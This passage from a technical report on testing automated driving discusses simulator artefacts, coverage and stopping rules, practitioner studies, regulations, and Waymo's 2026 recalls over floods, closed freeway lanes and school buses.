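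The researchers used a weaker definition of "fully realised" here than the one above. They counted a run if the chain of programs completed it, but did not separately check how well the images matched the prompts. The 304 runs therefore do not show that the driving systems faced fog or rain when the prompt called for them. For the same reason, WM-Cov presents the experiment as a test of its bookkeeping, not as evidence about the safety of either driving system.

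A second experiment, on artefacts, used 1,219 dangerous-looking events from TeraSim, a program that generates risky traffic situations in a conventional simulator. Of these, 230 were valid failures of the driving system, 299 were other valid safety-critical events, and 690 (57%) were artefacts. The researchers then compared ways of choosing 100 events for further study.

| How the events were chosen | Coverage | Valid failures | Artefacts or invalid events |
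|---|---|---|---|
| Highest risk | 9% | 100 | 0 |
| Highest coverage | 24% | 17 | 58 |
| WM-Cov | 23% | 99 | 0 |

The events WM-Cov selected gave high coverage and were almost all valid failures. But the selection contained no artefacts partly because the method subtracts points from events already labelled as artefacts, so this result depends on whether those labels are right. In a check of 141 events, the original labels matched those from a review in only 41% of cases, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.28 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Most of the disagreements were about which failures were duplicates, and the two sets of labels agreed on every artefact. However, the paper's own authors carried out the review, and labels that match could still be wrong about the real world.

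### A learned driver in a learned world

When both the driving system and the simulator are neural networks, they can have the same blind spots, especially if they learned from the same recordings. Suppose the truck maker's recordings contain very few cars towing unlit trailers. The perception network may overlook such a trailer, and the simulator may almost never generate one. The driving system could then pass ten thousand simulated cut-ins without being tested on an unlit trailer. Genie 3's broader collection of videos makes shared blind spots less likely for Waymo, at least for camera images. But ordinary videos contain no laser data, so the model must infer what a laser scanner would record from an elephant, probably without having been trained on an example.

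Filtering out artefacts creates another risk, because reviewers may discard real failures. Suppose a generated car disappears behind spray for half a second and the truck hits it. This could be a flaw in the generated video, or real spray could hide a car from a real camera in the same way. If the effect is real, a reviewer who dismisses it as a flaw discards the kind of failure that the tests should find. If reviewers wrongly dismissed 10% of the 529 valid events in the TeraSim experiment, they would lose about 53, and could miss a whole failure mode if those events had the same cause. If reviewers instead accepted all 1,219 events, engineers would look for faults that do not exist in 690 of them.

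Hand-built simulators have the same weaknesses as learned ones. Engineers also forget to include unlit trailers, and TeraSim's artefacts came from a conventional traffic simulator. But an engineer can usually trace a conventional artefact to a specific cause, such as a break in the map, and fix it, whereas a flickering car in a learned simulator can't be traced to a line of code.

The tester needs evidence from outside both networks to settle doubtful cases. Rebuilding the event in a physics simulator helps because that simulator has different flaws, and staging it in mixed reality on a track is better. The tester can also test the generator on recorded drives, including near misses, that neither network saw in training. The tester starts the generated scene from the first second of each recording, runs the same version of the driving software, and compares when the truck brakes with when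 it braked on the road. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) describes a similar approach for robot arms, which rebuilds scenes with Gaussian splatting and applies the same statistical correction as SureSim. The correction works with any simulator, learned or not, if the real runs are a random sample of the situations being tested.

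## Deciding when to stop, and what use on the road has shown

A tester can always run one more simulation, so a test campaign needs a stopping rule, but each of the usual rules can end the campaign too early.

| Stop when | Example for the truck | Why this may be too early |
|---|---|---|
| The bound on the failure probability is low enough | 3 million clean runs, for a limit of one collision in a million cut-ins | The disturbance model leaves out a cause of failure or makes it too rare |
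| Coverage reaches a target | Ten examples of every pairing of a tag with a category | The list of tags omits something that matters |
| Coverage has almost stopped growing | Fewer than one new type of situation in 200 runs | The generator cannot produce the missing types |
| New failure modes have become rare | No new failure mode in the last 500 runs of a search | The search keeps returning to failures it has already found |

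Of the stopping rules, only the bound gives an upper limit on how often the truck fails. It also requires the most testing, and the count of runs without a failure goes back to zero with every new version of the software.

The rule about new failure modes requires far fewer runs. After 500 runs without a new one, the tester can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.6% of further runs would produce one. But this applies only to further runs of the same search with the same settings, and a different search might find a new mode immediately.

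Comparing two searches gives a rough estimate of how many failure modes are still missing. Suppose one search finds 12 modes, another finds 10, and 6 appear in both. The second search found half of the first one's modes, so it probably found about half of all modes, which puts the total at about 20. The two searches together found 16, so about 4 are missing. This estimate is usually too low because both searches tend to find the same easy modes, which inflates the overlap.

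A single oversight can undermine all four rules. If nobody has thought of roadworks, they will be missing from the disturbance model, the tags, the generator and the search, and the tester can satisfy every rule without ever simulating them.

### When the generator runs out of ideas

Suppose real cut-ins fall into 60 types, but the scenario generator can produce only 50 of them, all equally often. After $N$ runs, the expected number of types seen is

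$$50\left(1 - \left(\tfrac{49}{50}\right)^N\right)$$

| Runs | Types seen, on average |
|---|---|
| 50 | 32 |
| 100 | 43 |
| 200 | 49 |
| 400 | 50 |

The second 200 runs add about one type, so the curve looks finished. It would look exactly the same if only 50 types existed.

The generator may lack the other ten types because its solver makes only small changes to its previous plan, as RoadLogic's did, or because nobody gave the generator the necessary objects. The tester can check for missing types by adding scenarios from an unrelated source. If the ten missing types are as common as the others, 100 recorded cut-ins will include about 17 examples of them. If they make up only one cut-in in 1,000, 100 recordings will probably include none.

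If the categories are too fine, almost every run counts as a new type and the curve never flattens, even if the new runs are no more informative than the old ones.

### Estimating what nobody has recorded

In 2019, Hauer and colleagues proposed a way to calculate how many recordings are enough. They used the coupon collector's problem, which is to work out how many packets a collector must buy to own every card in a set. Each recorded scenario is treated as a packet, and its type as the card inside. *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues, 2025) describes the method and applies it to motorway traffic.

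Nobody knows the full set of types, so the tester adds an imaginary one that no recording contains and assumes it has a probability $p_{new}$ of appearing in any one scenario. As in the 3/N rule for clean runs, the tester needs about $3/p_{new}$ scenarios to see the type at least once with 95% confidence. If $p_{new}$ is 1 in 10,000, that is about 30,000 recorded scenarios.

The full method covers all types together, common and rare. A program draws types at random, according to their frequencies, until each has appeared once, and records how many draws this took. It repeats this many times and reports the number of draws that was enough in 95% of the repeats. If there are ten rare types with a chance of 1 in 10,000 each, the number rises from 30,000 to about 53,000. For a hundred such types, it is about 76,000.

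These numbers are achievable. The drone recordings of German motorways contained about five scenarios per kilometre driven, so 30,000 scenarios would take about 6,000 kilometres. The whole collection of 200,000 would have a 95% chance of including any given type that makes up at least 1 in 67,000 scenarios. This holds only if the scenarios are independent draws from the whole ODD, but these were recorded at six places, and filming there for longer would not add scenarios with roadworks if none of the six has any.

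The number of scenarios needed also depends on how finely they are categorized. With 100 equally common types, about 750 scenarios would include them all with 95% confidence, while 1,000 types would need about 9,900. Roßberg and colleagues examine this trade-off with a neural network that sorts scenarios into a fixed number of types, which takes less expert knowledge than writing a list of tags. However, the network assigns every scenario to the nearest existing type, so a new kind of scenario would be placed in a familiar type unless the tester also checks how far it is from that type. The network's input also includes only the positions and speeds of vehicles, so a flooded lane would show up only if other drivers avoided it.

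The tester must also choose $p_{new}$, and the right value depends on how much the system will drive. Waymo provides more than half a million trips a week, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026). A situation that arises in one trip in a million would therefore occur about every two weeks.

Even when each missing type is rare, the missing types together may be common. A standard estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, is that the next scenario will be of a new type with a probability of about

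$$\frac{\text{number of types seen exactly once}}{\text{number of scenarios}}$$

If 30,000 recordings include 60 scenario types that appear only once, about one in every 500 future scenarios will be of a type not yet recorded. At that rate, a truck that meets 100 scenarios a day would meet a new type about every five days.

### How practitioners decide

Professional testers of these systems mostly combine several rules with their own judgement. Song, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *In the Driver's Seat*, interviewed nine experts from nine companies in six countries. Two used performance and coverage measures to decide whether to continue testing. Another compared the results with requirements set before the campaign. Two relied partly on experience when the boundary was unclear, and two said time and resources limited how much they could test.

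None of the nine reported an established method for judging when scenario coverage or realism is sufficient. One organised the evidence in an assurance case, a structured argument that breaks the claim "the system is safe" into smaller claims with evidence for each. This did not settle what "safe enough" means for the overall claim.

Two of the experts described waiting for the data to become saturated. They release a system, or move to the next stage, once they have enough driving data and the vehicle has behaved as expected over the accumulated distance. This applies the flattening curve to real miles instead of simulated runs, and it can mislead in the same way. For example, a fleet that drives the same streets through a dry summer may reach saturation before encountering a flood.

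The experts were also concerned that a network can behave differently after engineers convert and compress it to run on a vehicle's computer. This affects every stopping rule, because some of the tests may have been run on software that never reaches the road.

Nine interviews can show that a practice exists but not how common it is. The researchers recruited seven of the nine experts from their own contacts and did not inspect the companies' test processes.

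A second study from 2026, *From Research to Practice* by Song, Nouri and colleagues, asked four practitioners at a single carmaker for the main open questions in testing automated driving, then had five rate the resulting list of 12. The two top-rated questions, both at 4.4 out of 5, were how testing changes for end-to-end systems, in which one network turns sensor data into driving decisions, and how to argue that the testing of such systems is complete. How to handle an infinite space of scenarios scored 3.2, and which coverage measures define "enough testing" scored 2.8. These differences mean little because there were only five raters.

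The researchers then screened 1,389 papers and found 17 that addressed the two top questions. Sixteen cover generating dangerous scenarios and only one covers completeness. The imbalance is partly due to the researchers excluding work that did not explicitly target end-to-end systems, but it fits what the carmaker's staff told them. When 21 practitioners discussed the papers, they recognised many of the search methods and already used some, including a form of multilevel splitting. They were still unsure how to set a coverage target, what level is achievable and how coverage relates to safety.

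They also had practical reasons for not adopting more of the research. Many of their scenarios were recordings that they could not freely modify, and their infrastructure did not yet support large-scale simulation of arbitrary scenarios. They especially liked a method that computes the hardest situation a vehicle could still handle. For the truck behind a steady car, that would be a gap just above 3.1 metres, where the truck avoids a collision only by braking instantly. Differences between software versions show most clearly near such limits.

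### What regulators and standards ask for

Major regulations and standards require manufacturers to justify their decision to stop testing, but none sets a coverage score or a number of simulated miles at which testing may stop. The United Nations rules for driverless systems, for example, require a safety case, credible virtual test tools, and monitoring after release.

The European Union's Regulation 2022/1426, on the approval of fully automated vehicles, is more specific in places. It contains a minimum list of traffic scenarios, which apply if they can occur in the system's ODD, and a procedure for assessing the credibility of simulation tools. It also gives one death per 10 million hours of operation as an indicative acceptance criterion, though manufacturers may justify a different one. By the 3/N rule, demonstrating that rate directly would take 30 million hours without a death, or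 almost three and a half years for a thousand vehicles driving day and night.

ISO 21448, an international standard from 2022, helps to organise the argument. It covers hazards that arise even though nothing has broken, such as a perception network missing a car in spray. It classifies situations as known or unknown, and as safe or hazardous. For the truck, the braking car is a known hazard, and search methods can show how bad it is. A car towing an unlit trailer stays an unknown hazard until someone records or imagines one. The standard requires manufacturers to show that the remaining risk from known and unknown hazards is acceptable, but they set the acceptance criteria themselves.

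ISO 34502 provides a scenario-based method for testing automated driving on motorways. Its scenarios combine three kinds of difficulty: poor conditions for perception, the behaviour of other traffic, and disturbances to the vehicle's motion. For the cut-in, these could be low sun, a braking car and a slippery road. The tests have to cover reasonably foreseeable scenarios, and someone still has to decide which ones qualify.

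In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the road-safety regulator, NHTSA, intervenes mainly when a defect shows up in use. The resulting recall filings are public and provide some of the best evidence of what testing has missed.

### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, an unoccupied Waymo car came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles. It owns all of them, so the recall meant changing how they operate rather than calling them in to a garage.

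The developers had probably anticipated flooding to some degree, because the software could recognise such water. The defect applies to "higher speed roadways", where a car might slow but not stop. The tests may have included floods and fast roads but too rarely combined them. The requirement may not have obliged the car to stop, in which case a simulation could have contained this exact scene and counted it as a pass. The simulated water may also have been too shallow or too easy to judge. The filing does not mention simulation, so nobody outside Waymo can tell which explanation is right.

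As an interim measure, Waymo narrowed the ODD, using weather data and map changes to keep its cars away from faster roads when and where the flood risk was high. A month later, on 20 May, a storm flooded parts of Atlanta, and another unoccupied car got stuck. According to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Waymo suspends Atlanta service after sudden downpour traps driverless car*, Waymo said the water rose before the weather service had issued any alert and before the company's own triggers took effect.

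A journalist's taxi got stuck three times that day, according to AJC's *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026). It entered one flooded road at normal speed. Under a bridge, it chose the lane with more water, although cars in the other lane were getting through. The April car had slowed for the water, but the journalist's taxi apparently did not recognise it in time. That suggests at least two failure modes, and a test for one might not reveal another.

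The interim measure did not cover an obvious case, a flood without a weather alert. A pairwise array with "water on the road" and "weather alert" as factors would have included that combination. AJC asked Waymo how a car would respond to water from a burst main, which no weather alert would predict, and got no answer.

By 25 May, Waymo had suspended service in six US cities after flooding (Semafor, *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding*, 2026). The problem returned in November, when cars got stuck on flooded streets in San Francisco and the company paused service there (Campbell, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, 2026).

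### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's cars also drove into freeway construction zones. The spring figures come from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), and the autumn figures come from Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Incidents | What Waymo did |
|---|---|---|
| 11 April | 1, in Phoenix | Began its review on 20 April |
| 19 April | 5, in Phoenix | Restricted freeway driving until it had changed its operations |
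| 18 May | 7, in the San Francisco Bay Area | Restricted freeway driving again, updated the software from 16 June and resumed from 25 June |
| 1 October to 6 November | 8 | Reviewed together with the next three |
| 9 November | 3 | Stopped freeway trips nationwide and recalled 4,488 vehicles, with no final remedy yet |

In Phoenix, the cars drove past ramp closure signs they did not recognise and entered planned construction zones. Such signs may have been missing from the tests, or the simulated ones may have been easier to recognise than real ones, but the filing does not show whether either explanation is correct.

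In the Bay Area, seven cars drove between the cones that separated their lane from a closed one. Waymo says the software put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. The first cause suggests that testing missed a combination of conditions. A car could pass one test with cones and another with a hazard in its own lane, but drive between the cones to avoid the hazard when it meets both. In *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*, the safety specialist Koopman suggests that the cars may have been getting around backed-up traffic.

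The autumn incidents are harder to classify, because Waymo says only that they arose from "unusual circumstances", according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. On 5 November, three cars entered a construction zone near Burlingame. The next day, a car tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic on purpose. California's motor vehicle department banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the department pointed out that the incidents came after Waymo had taken corrective action for those in May. None of the closed-lane incidents behind the November recall caused a collision or an injury.

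At half a million trips a week, eleven incidents in 40 days amount to about one in 260,000 trips. A tester who simulated random trips would need about 780,000 of them for a 95% chance of seeing an incident. But the 13 spring incidents happened on only three days, which suggests that a particular layout of signs or cones could mislead one car after another. If so, a handful of simulations with that layout would have exposed the fault.

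### An officer out of sight, and school buses

Waymo filed a second recall on the same day as the November freeway recall, this one involving a collision on 8 May. A police officer signalled a Waymo car to stop at an intersection, and it stopped. Passing traffic then hid the officer, the intersection looked clear, and the car moved off and collided with a vehicle that emerged from behind a large obstruction, according to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*.

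The software could evidently follow an officer's signal, but it apparently stopped obeying once the officer was out of sight. A covering array could include "officer present" and "view blocked" in the same test and still miss this failure, because the failure occurs only when the view is blocked after the signal. Waymo finished updating the software on 6 November. It is unclear from the public accounts whether Waymo had ever simulated this sequence.

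The school-bus recall of December 2025 looks more like a fault introduced by an update. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* limits the defect to software released on or after 20 August 2025 and before a new version on 5 November. In the first incident listed, a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus, then drove on before the bus had folded in its stop arm. If older versions handled this correctly, running the same school-bus scenarios on the old and new software might have revealed the difference before release.

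In November 2026, NHTSA began examining whether the repair had worked. The Straits Times reported that most of the known violations occurred after Waymo said the new software was in place.

### Billions of simulated miles

When Waymo introduced its World Model in February 2026, it said its software had driven billions of miles in virtual worlds. That is far more than its cars have driven on real roads. The recalls show why such a total is hard to interpret. Suppose a closed lane next to a second hazard occurs once in 10 million miles of real driving. Five billion simulated miles would include about 500 examples if they had the same mix of situations as real driving, but none if the simulator never closed a lane.

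The simulations may still have been useful despite these failures. Nobody outside the company knows how many other faults the simulations exposed before release, and Waymo's rate of serious crashes is well below that of human drivers on similar streets. Its cars can have a low crash rate and still fail repeatedly in rare situations, because those situations contribute little to an average over hundreds of millions of miles.

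Some failures involve a whole fleet and would not appear in a simulation of one car. Semafor reports that a 2025 power cut in San Francisco made Waymo cars stop in the middle of streets, and that at least a hundred Baidu taxis stopped in traffic in a Chinese city in April 2026. A statistical bound that treats each car as independent would badly underestimate the chance of a hundred stopping at once.

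### Turning an incident into tests

After an incident, engineers can rebuild the scene from the vehicle's log and add it to the tests that every new version must pass. They should first check that the old software fails in the rebuilt scene. If it passes, the reconstruction lacks whatever caused the failure, and a pass by the new version doesn't show that the failure is fixed. Recreating a failure can be difficult. One tester in the interview study described critical failures that occurred only occasionally and were hard to reproduce under identical conditions, and another had trouble getting complete logs from vehicles in other regions.

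A repair should be tested on variations of the reconstructed scene, because it may work only for that scene. For the Bay Area incidents, the tests could vary the spacing of the cones, the car's speed, the light, the type of second hazard and its distance. With four values each, these five factors have 1,024 combinations, but 16 tests can cover every pair of values. Running each test ten times, because results can change between runs, would take about two hours on one machine at 47 seconds a run.

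Even then, the engineers need to check on the road whether the repair worked. The 13 spring incidents occurred within 38 days. If they were independent, nine days without another would be enough to show with 95% confidence that the rate had fallen. But they all happened on three days, and if each day's incidents had a single cause, the engineers would need 38 days without another. Neither figure is adjusted for the restrictions on freeway driving in April, which reduced the cars' exposure.

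### Narrowing the ODD

Narrowing the ODD is faster than repairing software, and it protects people while engineers work on the repair. Waymo did it on the day of the April flood. How well it works depends on whether the vehicle can detect that it is about to leave the permitted conditions. A freeway ban is easy to enforce because maps show which roads are freeways. A ban on deep water is harder to enforce because maps don't show where a blocked drain will cause the next flood, and a car that can't recognise deep water can't detect that it is breaking the ban.

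Deciding when to lift the restriction raises the stopping question again. The California ban will remain until Waymo shows that its corrective action works, and CBS News mentions no number of closed lanes that the cars must first handle correctly. To show with 95% confidence that a car wrongly enters fewer than one closed lane in 1,000, Waymo would need 3,000 varied encounters without an error. Simulation could supply them quickly if the cones, signs and other hazards are realistic enough. Waymo is also continuing freeway tests with specialists behind the wheel.

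### Monitoring in use

Monitoring finds failures that nobody thought to simulate. For example, Waymo's field monitoring identified the first listed school-bus incident. Monitoring is most useful if somebody reacts to the first event. In Phoenix, five more cars had entered construction zones by the time the company's safety committee began to review the incident of 11 April. Automatically comparing the cars' positions with published road closures could have raised an alarm that day, at least for planned roadworks.

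Engineers can also use logs to find problems before anything goes wrong. Warning signs include hard braking near cones, a car that slows for water and then speeds up, and an object that disappears from the perception system's list for several images in a row. If such events become more frequent after an update, they can return to the previous version while they investigate.

Finally, monitoring vehicles on the road provides a growth curve of new failure types that does not depend on a scenario generator. Between September 2025 and November 2026, Waymo had trouble with school buses, a power cut, floods, closed lanes and a hidden police officer. On that evidence, the curve has not flattened, partly because the fleet kept expanding into new cities and onto new kinds of road.
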